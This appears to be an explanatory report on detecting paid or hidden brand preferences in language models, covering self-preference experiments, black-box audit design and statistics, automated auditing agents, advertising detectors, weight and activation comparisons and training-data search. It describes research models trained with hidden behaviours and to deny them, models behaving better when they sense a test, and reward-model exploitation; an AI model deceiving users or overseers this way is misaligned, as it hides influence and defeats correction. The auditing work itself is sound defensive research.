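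In a third test, AI coding assistants picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, and the researchers had labelled them at random with other models' names. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's assistant chose the answer labelled as an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Chance would give 25% for each. OpenAI's assistant favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Telling Anthropic's assistant to read only the information needed for a fair assessment removed its preference.

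The models rarely warned the user about possible bias. In the career test, most mentioned it in less than 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, and raised a possible conflict of interest in more than half its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

These results are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others. They also didn't test whether models recommend their developers' products, so Parikh's results are more direct evidence on that point. Still, in both sets of results, Anthropic's models lean towards Anthropic and Google's models, if anything, lean slightly away from Google.

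The cause of these preferences is unknown. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes how the model should behave, including how it should relate to the company. Training on such material could produce some loyalty without anyone intending to boost sales. If a company's commercial interest were enough to explain these preferences, Google's models should favour Google.

### Why a preference does not reveal a payment

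As the first section explained, Fennick's 19% could have several causes besides a payment. Many runners may be searching for it after its marathon win, its shoes may be better, or it may have flooded the web with its own articles.

The explanations also overlap. Good products tend to get more reviews, so more is written about them, and a company that can afford to pay an AI developer can usually afford to advertise too. Brands that pay for placement would therefore probably be among those that models were likely to recommend anyway.

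Comparing Fennick with its competitors doesn't help much in telling whether it paid, because unpaid brands differ so widely. Five makes of drill appeared in every list and two well-known ones in none, though nothing suggests that anyone paid. The 7 points that Fennick might have bought would not stand out against that range. A brand is about as likely to reach 19% without a payment as with one, so the figure alone is no evidence of payment.

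A name swap removes differences in the stated facts, but it can't show where the preference for the name came from. If a page ranked 0.44 places higher under Fennick's name than under an invented one, its advantage would match that of the average real brand in the Italian experiment. A paid preference of that size would look like ordinary familiarity. To attribute any of it to a payment, an investigator would need a baseline, for example from an earlier version of the model.

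A low mention rate doesn't rule out paid placement. A brand that paid to raise its rate from 2% to 9% would still look unpopular, and an investigator who checked only the models' favourites would miss it.

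## Can an auditor detect it by questioning the model?

An auditor can question a model to find out whether it recommends a brand more often than the previous version did, but not whether anyone paid for the change. This is called a black-box audit because the auditor can only ask the model questions and read its answers. It doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so a regulator, a journalist or one of Fennick's competitors could run one.

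### Choosing brands and writing questions

The auditor first chooses markets and lists the brands in each, again from outside market data. The list should include each brand's other names, because otherwise a new version of the model that wrote "Glide 3" where the old one wrote "Fennick Glide 3" would seem to have dropped the brand. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking* counted spelling variants, abbreviations and product lines as the same brand.

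The questions must not favour any brand, and the auditor should not choose them to confirm a suspicion. *The Popular Get More Popular* randomly sampled commercial search terms that named no brand, across levels of popularity, with at most two from any sub-topic. A model then turned each term into a question under a fixed instruction. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, generated more than 2,000 questions on ten topics as different kinds of user might ask them, and converted the free-form answers into ranked lists. Gemini and GPT models favoured American brands and culture whichever kind of user was asking, which would have been hard to establish from a handful of questions written by one person.

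Small changes in wording can change the answer that models give most often. Parikh put four forms of the same request to 102 models in 42 categories. The baseline was the models' most common answer in each category to requests like "Name a running shoe brand". That answer changed in 6 categories when he wrote "choose" instead of "name", in 16 when he asked for a recommendation, and in 26 when he asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?" An auditor therefore has to use identical wording with both versions of a model, and should prefer the wording that shoppers use.

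Turning web search off removes the influence of retrieved pages. Sending each question through the developer's API in a new session also avoids the chatbot's system prompt and anything it has stored about the user. The answers then depend mostly on the weights. But the public uses the app, so the auditor should repeat some of the questions there with search on. If Fennick gains only in the app, the cause is more likely to be search results or the operator's instructions than the weights.

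### Repeating the questions and swapping the names

The auditor must also decide how many times to ask each question. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulated comparisons based on a single question. With five answers on each side, the comparison detected even a large difference less than a fifth of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 answers.

He advises auditors to run a small pilot and work out the number of repeats from it:

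$$\text{repeats} = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance among answers to the same question}}{\text{variance between questions}}$$

For 250 varied questions, one or two repeats were enough for real differences between questions to account for 80% of the variation in the averages. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the number of repeats needed could not be determined from the data. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats for every audit, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data his software had generated. He is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

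The auditor can then run the name swap from the previous section on both versions of the model. Suppose the old version ranks the same product page 0.4 places higher under Fennick's name than under an invented one, and the new version ranks it 1.1 places higher. The new weights must treat the name differently from the old ones, since nothing else on the page has changed. A swap would not detect a paid preference for cushioned shoes in general, so the auditor should also count how often the answers recommend each type of product.

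### Comparing versions and rival models

Suppose the auditor finds that Fennick's mention rate has risen from 12% to 19% between two versions of a model. A set of matched rivals, similar to Fennick in price, size and starting mention rate, has gone from 12% to 13% on average. Fennick's excess is

$$(19 - 12) - (13 - 12) = 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Subtracting the rivals' gain removes changes that affected shoe brands in general, such as a new model version that typically lists four brands per answer instead of three. It does not remove the effect of news about Fennick alone, such as its marathon win.

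Other developers' models can help with that, because they learn from much of the same web. If Fennick's fame has grown, its mention rate should have risen in their new versions too:

| | Old versions | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fennick, suspected model | 12% | 19% | +7 |
| Matched rivals, suspected model | 12% | 13% | +1 |
| Fennick, other developers' models | 12% | 16% | +4 |
| Matched rivals, other developers' models | 12% | 13% | +1 |

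In these invented figures, Fennick has an excess of 6 points in the suspected model and 3 points in the others. The 3-point difference is specific to the suspected model and worth investigating.

The comparison with other developers' models could still overstate or understate the payment's effect. If the other developers collected their web pages before the marathon, their models would understate the effect of the news, and the comparison would overstate the effect of the payment. If Fennick paid more than one developer, or the other models learned from the suspected model's answers, the comparison would hide part of the payment's effect.

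The spread of the rivals' changes matters as much as their average. Fennick's gain of 7 points stands out if nearly all the rivals moved by between 0 and 2 points, but not if their changes ranged from −8 to +10, however many answers the auditor collected. Wide spreads are quite likely, given how far ordinary training moved brand choices in Parikh's open models. The auditor can check by treating each rival in turn as the suspect, calculating its excess in the same way, and counting how many have a larger excess than Fennick.

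Auditors also have to save each model's answers to a standard set of questions at every release. Developers retire old models, so someone who becomes suspicious after a release may have no earlier version left to question. Żatuchin adds that a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the version's name. He recommends comparing answers from the same named version on different dates to see how much they drift before attributing a difference to new weights.

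### How many answers does it take?

To compare two mention rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the auditor needs roughly this many answers from each version:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the rise that the auditor wants to detect. The two *z* values depend on the error rates the auditor will accept. At the usual 5% level, a brand whose rate has not changed triggers a false alarm one time in twenty, so $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96. With 80% power, the test detects four out of five real changes of the stated size, so $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84.

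For a rise from 10% to 13%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031 and the denominator is 0.03² = 0.0009. The squared sum of the *z* values is about 7.85. The result is 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 answers per version. A rise half that size, from 10% to 11.5%, would take about 6,700 answers per version.

An auditor with no particular suspect has to test many brands at once. If 1,000 brands have not changed, about 50 of them will trigger a false alarm at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each brand is tested at the 0.005% level. That raises $z_{\alpha}$ from 1.96 to 4.06 and the squared sum from 7.85 to about 24. The auditor then needs about 5,400 answers per version, roughly three times as many as for a single brand.

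This is affordable, because a single answer about running shoes provides data on every shoe brand. If the 1,000 brands belong to 50 markets, the audit needs 50 × 5,400 = 270,000 answers per version. Assuming each answer costs one cent, they would cost $2,700.

*The Popular Get More Popular* used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the brands an audit flags. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the threshold down the list. With 1,000 brands, the threshold is still 0.005% for the strongest result but rises to 0.1% for the twentieth. An auditor listing brands for further investigation might prefer this correction, but one about to accuse a company by name should want the stricter test.

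Fennick's rise from 12% to 19% is easier to detect than the 3-point rise in the calculation. An auditor needs about 420 answers per version if Fennick was the suspect from the start, and about 1,270 if it was one of 1,000 brands checked. The 3 points left after comparison with other developers' models are much harder to detect, because every rate in the subtraction adds chance variation. Even if Fennick is the only suspect and the comparison includes enough other models to make their average almost exact, the auditor would need about 4,400 answers from each version of each model.

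All these figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about shoppers' questions in general. Asking 177 questions ten times each is therefore better than asking one question 1,770 times. The auditor should put the same questions to both versions and calculate the uncertainty by question. *The Popular Get More Popular* did this: it drew 1,000 random samples of its questions, keeping all the answers to each question together, and measured how much the result varied. If most of Fennick's gain came from a few questions, this method would produce a wide range, and the auditor would need more questions.

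### What else changed?

An auditor who has found a real excess still has to look for innocent causes. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking* collected figures on advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google searches and Wikipedia page views for each brand. The auditor could collect the same figures for Fennick and its rivals, and add product launches, price cuts, test reports and recalls. The relevant period starts when the developer stopped collecting text for the earlier version and ends when it stopped for the later one. Those dates may be many months before the versions were released.

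This kind of checking can explain an excess but cannot prove that one was bought. If searches for Fennick doubled after the marathon, that could explain the excess without a payment, although Fennick could have paid as well. If nothing happened to Fennick, the cause might still be a new batch of training data or a new model rating the answers, but the auditor then has good reason to ask the developer for records.

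### Automated auditors

The procedure described so far tests only for a preference among brands. Researchers have also built AI systems that question a model to look for many kinds of undesirable behaviour. Anthropic released the best known, Petri, in October 2025. The user writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the users and software tools in a conversation of several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. In its first trial, on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

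Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set of seed instructions to 181, rewrote many of the old ones to be more realistic, and added a filter that sends back implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the rewrites and the filter cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. This should be a smaller problem for a brand audit, because a question about running shoes presumably looks less like a test than a staged opportunity for sabotage does. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that it is independent of any AI developer.

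To measure how well such auditors work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit it. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and summarising information in ways that promote the model itself. None is a preference for a paying brand, though self-promotion is fairly close.

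Their investigator is another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
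| Conversation and batches of answers whose opening words it supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation and batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Conversation and batches of plain text continued by the target | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, largely because the investigator used them too little or used them badly. The techniques also require more control over the model's input than a chat window gives, so an outside auditor may not be able to use them on a commercial chatbot.

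Petri's summaries helped the investigator find some behaviours and distracted it from others. With the summaries, it identified models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. In runs where it read the summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes misconduct, so an auditor looking for favoured brands would have to write new ones.

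The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their own behaviour. It fell to 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer would probably teach a brand preference through examples or product pages, since it would have no reason to write documents about the model's bias. If the developer has also trained the model to deny the preference, 22.2% may therefore be the better guide.

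Ordinary conversation reliably exposed behaviours that appear in everyday answers, including flattery and self-promotion, which is encouraging for brand audits. However, every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that had none. If an investigator makes ten guesses per model, publishing them all would also produce many false accusations.

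These tools can miss a hidden brand preference even when they are used to look for preferences. Petri, with instructions rewritten for this purpose, identified Talaei and colleagues' planted Fanta preference in 33% of sessions, and AuditBench's investigator identified it in 17%. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits rarely exposed a narrow hidden loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to.

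### Is a paid brand easier to find than a hidden loyalty?

In a brand audit, the auditor can list the likely beneficiaries, which are companies that sell something people ask chatbots about. Many of them already advertise. Lamerton and Roger suggest checking candidates one at a time against similar names, but warn that this takes a great deal of testing when the auditor must also guess the circumstances that trigger the loyalty. Shopping questions avoid most of that testing, because the auditor can check each answer for bias toward any brand in the market.

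More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns in ChatGPT, but testing that many brands takes only moderately more answers in each market than testing 1,000. With a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 brands, detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 7,800 answers per version in each market, compared with 5,400 for 1,000 brands. The auditor would also need to cover more markets.

A paid preference also has to appear in ordinary answers to be worth much, whereas a secret loyalty might matter only on rare occasions. An auditor can therefore look for a paid preference by asking the questions shoppers ask. The main kind this could miss is a preference that affects only some users, such as beginners. Similarly, in one of AuditBench's hidden behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this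 through ordinary conversation. When the target had to write user messages itself, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Brand audits should include questions from different kinds of buyer, and compare results for each kind as well as the overall average.

Once the auditor suspects a particular behaviour, they can test for it with a more specialised tool. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes one behaviour specified by a researcher, generates scenarios for it and measures how often and how severely it occurs. The auditor could specify "recommends Fennick when another shoe better fits the user's needs".

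Results are harder to interpret when the suspected influence is commercial. A single transcript could be strong evidence of a model's secret loyalty to a politician. But one recommendation of a decent running shoe isn't suspicious, and even thousands may reflect only the shoe's popularity. I think auditors are more likely to find the brand that paid than to find a narrow loyalty, but less likely to recognise it as evidence of hidden influence.

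### Asking the model directly

The simplest test is to ask the chatbot whether anybody has paid for it to recommend Fennick, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from a denial. A model trained on examples that favour Fennick would not learn from them that a contract exists, so it could deny a payment it has no information about. A developer can also train a model to deny a preference. Many of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues studied readily admitted their hidden behaviour at first, but rarely did so after the researchers trained them not to confess.

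A confession is more useful, but only as a lead, because models can confess to things they haven't done. When the researchers altered their models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Models that had learned from documents about their own behaviour also confessed more readily than those that had learned from examples, as one would expect if confessing depends on having read a description.

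Asking the model for its reasons and then checking them may help more. If a chatbot gives Fennick's lightness as its reason for choosing it, the auditor can edit the product description to make a rival lighter and see whether the choice changes. The auditor is then relying on the model's behavior rather than its description of itself.

### Detectors of advertising text

Other research looks for advertising in the answer itself. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat to 4,868 commercial searches. They had GPT-4 insert advertisements into copies of these answers, with each advertisement confined to one sentence, then trained two small language models to recognise the altered sentences. The better model generally found more than 90% of the advertisements, and more than 90% of the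 answers it flagged contained one. GPT-4, without special training, found 77% on a mixed test set, and over half of the answers it flagged contained no advertisement.

Some of those false alarms were reasonable. Three people reviewed 50 answers that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged, and for 26 of them a majority agreed that the text read like advertising. Copilot and YouChat had apparently picked up the tone of the company web pages they had retrieved. GPT-4 had also introduced 399 of its advertisements with the words "for those who", and the trained detectors had learned to recognize this phrasing. A detector that relies on such phrasing may fail when another model writes the advertisements.

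Later detectors are much better. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes two detectors entered in a competition. Both judge an answer from its text alone, as an outsider would have to. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on overt and discreet advertisements written by older and newer models. Most did worse on the discreet ones. The best detector, which labels each word instead of whole sentences, still found at least 98.8% of advertisements in every style. The lightest detectors, which would suit an ad blocker on a phone, did badly. One found 91% of advertisements like those it had trained on, but only 43% of discreet ones by newer models.

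Even with the best detector, many alarms would be false if advertisements were rare. In a test where nearly a third of the answers contained an advertisement, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean answers. At that rate, if only one answer in 1,000 contained an advertisement, roughly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

These detectors look for text added to an answer, so they might catch a model trained to promote an invented company at the end of its summaries, as in the Gibble experiment. They are much less suited to detecting a preference in the weights that changes which shoe the model recommends. When a payment raises a model's mention rate for Fennick from 12% to 19%, 7 of every 19 Fennick recommendations are due to the money, but they can read exactly like the other 12, so a detector can't identify them by their wording.

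An auditor could still run a detector on answers from both versions of a model and compare the results for each brand. If the new version mentioned Fennick no more often but described it in advertising language twice as often, the detector would reveal a change that counting mentions alone would miss.

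## What can an auditor find with the weights and the training data?

An auditor who has the suspect model and a copy from before the preference was planted can sometimes identify the favored brand without guessing it first. The training data may then show where the preference came from. So far, the best results come from small models with strong preferences, and searching the data works much less well when the examples that caused the preference never name the brand.

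Access to the weights also makes it easier to measure how strongly a model favors a brand the auditor already suspects of paying for placement. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token. An auditor who can read those probabilities can ask for a single running shoe brand and get the chance that the model will say "Fennick" from one run, instead of estimating it from hundreds of repeated answers. The auditor still needs to ask many different questions.

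### Distill to Detect

Talaei and colleagues developed a method, Distill to Detect, for finding preferences that a model reveals only when asked about a particular subject. Their altered model named Fanta in half of its answers to 50 questions about favourite soft drinks, but hardly ever in answers to 60 questions about other things. An auditor who never asked about soft drinks would see nothing odd. But planting the preference also slightly changed the probabilities that the model calculates on unrelated prompts, and Distill to Detect uses those changes to find the preference.

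The auditor starts with the original model, as it was before anyone added the preference, and keeps its weights fixed. To this they attach a cartridge, a small block of adjustable numbers that acts as though the model had read a short text before every prompt. It contains a few million numbers at most, compared with 3 billion in the model. The auditor then trains only the cartridge, on 5,000 everyday requests, until the original model's predictions resemble the suspect's as closely as possible. Training minimises

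$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_{S}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{S}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\alpha}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is a request and *y* a possible next token. The suspect model gives that token the probability $\pi_S(y \mid x)$, and the original model with cartridge *α* gives it $\pi_\alpha(y \mid x)$. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. The $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages this divergence over the requests.

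Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions in many unrelated ways, most of which matter only for certain prompts, and the cartridge is too small to copy them all. Copying a change that affects all 5,000 requests closes part of the gap on every one of them, whereas copying a new habit in French grammar might help with 20. The cartridge picks up a preference for Fanta because that preference shifts predictions in the same direction on many prompts. It drops the scattered changes, including those that kept the suspect from mentioning Fanta on other subjects. The resulting model brings up Fanta far more readily than the suspect does, and the auditor can question it with the usual tools.

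Measurements on a second planted preference, for owls, support this explanation. Talaei and colleagues split the change in the model's predictions into components. The eight strongest contained 86% of the push towards owls but only 51% of the overall change. The effect was strongest with a cartridge equivalent to 16 tokens and weakened with larger ones, as one would expect if their extra capacity lets them capture the scattered changes too.

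The researchers then ran Petri and AuditBench's investigator 30 times each on the Fanta models:

| Model questioned | Petri named Fanta | AuditBench's investigator named Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 33% | 17% |
| Original with cartridge | 100% | 67% |
| Original with a larger adapter (LoRA) | 47% | 20% |
| Original, all weights retrained to imitate the suspect | 47% | 40% |

The two larger imitations did learn the preference and named Fanta in at least 70% of their answers about soft drinks. But they also learned from the suspect model not to reveal it elsewhere, so the auditing tools usually missed it.

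The improvement matters even more because the auditor also reported false findings. In roughly 25% of sessions, it concluded that the model was biased towards nuclear energy, although nobody had planted that bias. An auditor would have had trouble telling that false result from the 33% for Fanta on the suspect model, but 100% leaves little doubt.

Talaei and colleagues tested only models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the results were weaker on the larger one. Petri's detection of Fanta in that model rose from 8% to 47%, so Petri still missed it in more than half of the sessions. The method also requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

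Success may also depend on how someone planted the preference. The researchers trained the suspect to imitate a copy of itself that was following a standing instruction. A cartridge acts on the model much as an instruction does, so it was well suited to recovering this one. The researchers warn that planted documents or direct edits to the weights might spread the preference across too many small changes for a cartridge to capture. Later training on other subjects is less of a problem. After they trained the owl model further on mathematics, Petri still named owls in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge.

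A weak preference may also escape detection. Talaei and colleagues argue that a preference too weak for the method to detect would be unlikely to change the model's behaviour much. But in advertising, a gain of a few percentage points can be worth paying for.

The method's false-alarm rate is also unclear, because every model it was tested on had a planted preference. Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce consistent preferences, such as the smaller Olmo 3 model's sudden preference for pesto. A cartridge would presumably amplify that as readily as a paid preference for Fanta.

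### Other ways to compare two versions

An auditor with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, did this for versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparing each chatbot with the base model it came from. They split the difference into separate directions and kept the largest, more than 1,000 per model. To interpret a direction, they ran a million chatbot conversations through the model, picked the 20 with the most extreme values along it, and had GPT-5.1 describe what these had in common in ten words or fewer.

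The word "marketing" appeared in the descriptions of two directions in OLMo and five each in Qwen and Llama. This probably reflects requests for marketing copy, not a preference for anyone's products. All three models also had directions concerned with writing prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan found such prompts in about one in a thousand of OLMo's fine-tuning examples. Nothing suggests that Midjourney paid for this, but the method found a product's name that came from a tiny share of the data, without anyone suspecting it in advance.

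In the same check, the method missed a whole topic. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, but none of the descriptions mentioned politics. The method also finds only behaviour that occurs in the test conversations. If none of them is about running shoes, it can't find a preference for Fennick, so an auditor looking for brand preferences should add the shopping questions used in a black-box audit.

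Another approach compares activations, the numbers a model calculates while it reads, instead of the weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. They translated the average into words, and also amplified it to see how the model's answers changed. An AI agent that received these results and could ask both versions five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 altered models. An agent that could only ask questions identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

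One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent identified that preference without asking any questions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one preference.

The 91% is probably too optimistic for a commercial chatbot. The altered models had trained on narrow material, and Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting to it. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces a chatbot, left little or no trace. Slipping some Fennick examples into a developer's normal fine-tuning data would be closer to broad fine-tuning.

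Subtracting weights also requires two versions with a common origin. A new model often starts from fresh weights, which makes subtracting its predecessor's weights meaningless. Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning one set of features, or recognisable patterns of activation, for both models. An auditor can then look for features that only one model uses. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested an improved version on ten altered models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and reliably found the features responsible for the altered behaviour. Their version worked about as well as methods that don't use such features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs, which would let an auditor compare successive releases or two companies' models.

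All these comparisons need a version of the model without the preference. If the preference entered during fine-tuning, the base model can serve as that version. If it came from pretraining, the base model already has it, and the auditor would need a copy saved partway through. Even that won't help if the developer spread the paid pages evenly over pretraining, because every saved copy will have learned from some of them.

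### Training a model to describe what it learned

A model's own account of its preferences is poor evidence, but some researchers have trained models to give better accounts. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour. Anyone with the weights can then attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask how its behaviour has changed.

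With this tool, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internal states. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method of any kind. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best questioning technique, so the advantage over good questioning may be small.

The adapter was much worse at reporting behaviours that the model already had before the researchers made the copies. It described two such behaviours correctly in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were added after copying. It would have the same difficulty with a preference learned in pretraining.

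The adapter's main weakness is false reports. It tended to describe behaviours from its training even when the model had none of them. Shenoy and colleagues expect an adapter to do best on the kinds of behaviour it has trained on, so a developer could train one on copies of the model that each favour a known brand. The auditor would first have to run it on clean models to see how often it wrongly reported a favoured brand.

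Most of this work assumes that somebody planted the behaviour on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead trained adapters to report unplanned changes in safety, using 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. The adapters worked to some extent on models and types of harm absent from their training data. Many brand preferences are probably side effects of training too, and an auditor would want to find them.

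### How much does the training data help?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people with different levels of access could find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

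One team's failure is weak evidence, but later experiments support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test in which the auditor was an AI system. Earlier tools for reading a model's internal states had succeeded in this kind of test by leading the auditor to the training data that revealed the model's hidden motive. When the auditor had no access to that data, it found the motive in less than 3% of attempts.

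A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), raised this to between 12% and 15%. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions become more informative.

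However, an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the score compares lists of numbers and doesn't check the claims in the text. Anthropic acknowledges that the tool sometimes produces false details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so reading whole transcripts with it takes too much computation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims but found that longer training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

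An auditor can also find a behaviour without finding the reason for it. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a replica of the model from the four-team experiment, which had 52 habits. With the adapter, the model's answers described 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but never the aim behind them all. In Anthropic's version of the game, one habit was putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor looking for commercial influence might have suspected a chocolate maker, but the model had learned that its graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

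Internal features on their own have been less useful than clever questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues tested one model that argued against regulating AI, and ordinary conversation exposed this in only 1 of 16 runs. Labels for the model's internal features raised that to 8, but having the model continue plain text raised it to 15. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, tools for examining internals did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. The investigator often failed to see what a clue meant. In another model, for example, it found features about the format of programming puzzles but never worked out that the model was faking its solutions. A feature labelled with a brand name, such as "Fanta", would be easier to interpret.

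### Searching the training data

The simplest search is to count brand names. Famous brands appear often for innocent reasons, so the auditor should compare the final training text with the pages the developer originally collected. If the brand Fennick appears on 2 of every million collected pages but 14 of every million pages in the training text, some step between collection and training made it seven times as common.

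That could still be innocent, because the developer in the example by Ettinger and colleagues repeats its highest-graded pages seven times. The auditor should check pages about rival shoes that received the same quality grade. If the developer repeated Fennick's pages seven times and the rivals' only twice, the difference would need an explanation. This comparison would miss a campaign by outsiders, because their articles would already be among the collected pages. To find such a campaign, the auditor could look for a sudden increase in pages about Fennick from one collection date to the next.

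A count also does not distinguish praise from criticism, so a model has to read the examples. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading a million fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each would cost $50. Reading Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text would cost $590,000, so it makes sense to search that text for brand names first and have the model read only the matches.

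Classifying only a sample takes even less work, and Zhong and Raghunathan did this with 3,000 of OLMo's examples. If 0.25% of the data were altered, as in the smallest Gibble experiment, a sample of that size would contain about seven or eight altered examples, but if only one example in 100,000 were altered, it would most likely contain none.

Knowing what to ask the model about each example is harder. A general rating for bias missed the Gibble advertisements, so an auditor would probably do better to have the model record which brand each example recommends and who supplied the example, then total the results. The totals could reveal a pattern that isn't apparent from a single example, such as 25 friendly mentions of Fennick from the same contractor.

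Neither counting nor reading works if the text never names the brand. In fairly simple cases, such as examples that steer beginners towards cushioned shoes, the auditor can find the examples by also recording the type of product. Subliminal learning is much harder to catch because the text isn't about shoes. The statistical test by Cho and colleagues requires a guess at the hidden preference, but an auditor could run it once for each brand on a list.

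### Tracing an answer back to the data

An auditor can also start with a suspicious answer and look for the training examples that made it more likely. The direct way is to retrain the model without an example and see what changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

$$\text{influence}(z) \approx -\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{Fennick} \mid q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

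*z* is a training example, *q* is the question about shoes, *θ* stands for the weights and *L*(*z*) is the model's error on *z*. Training on *z* pushes the weights in the direction $-\nabla_\theta L(z)$. The matrix *H* measures how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts the push into the resulting change in the weights. The first term measures how much that change raises the log probability of recommending Fennick.

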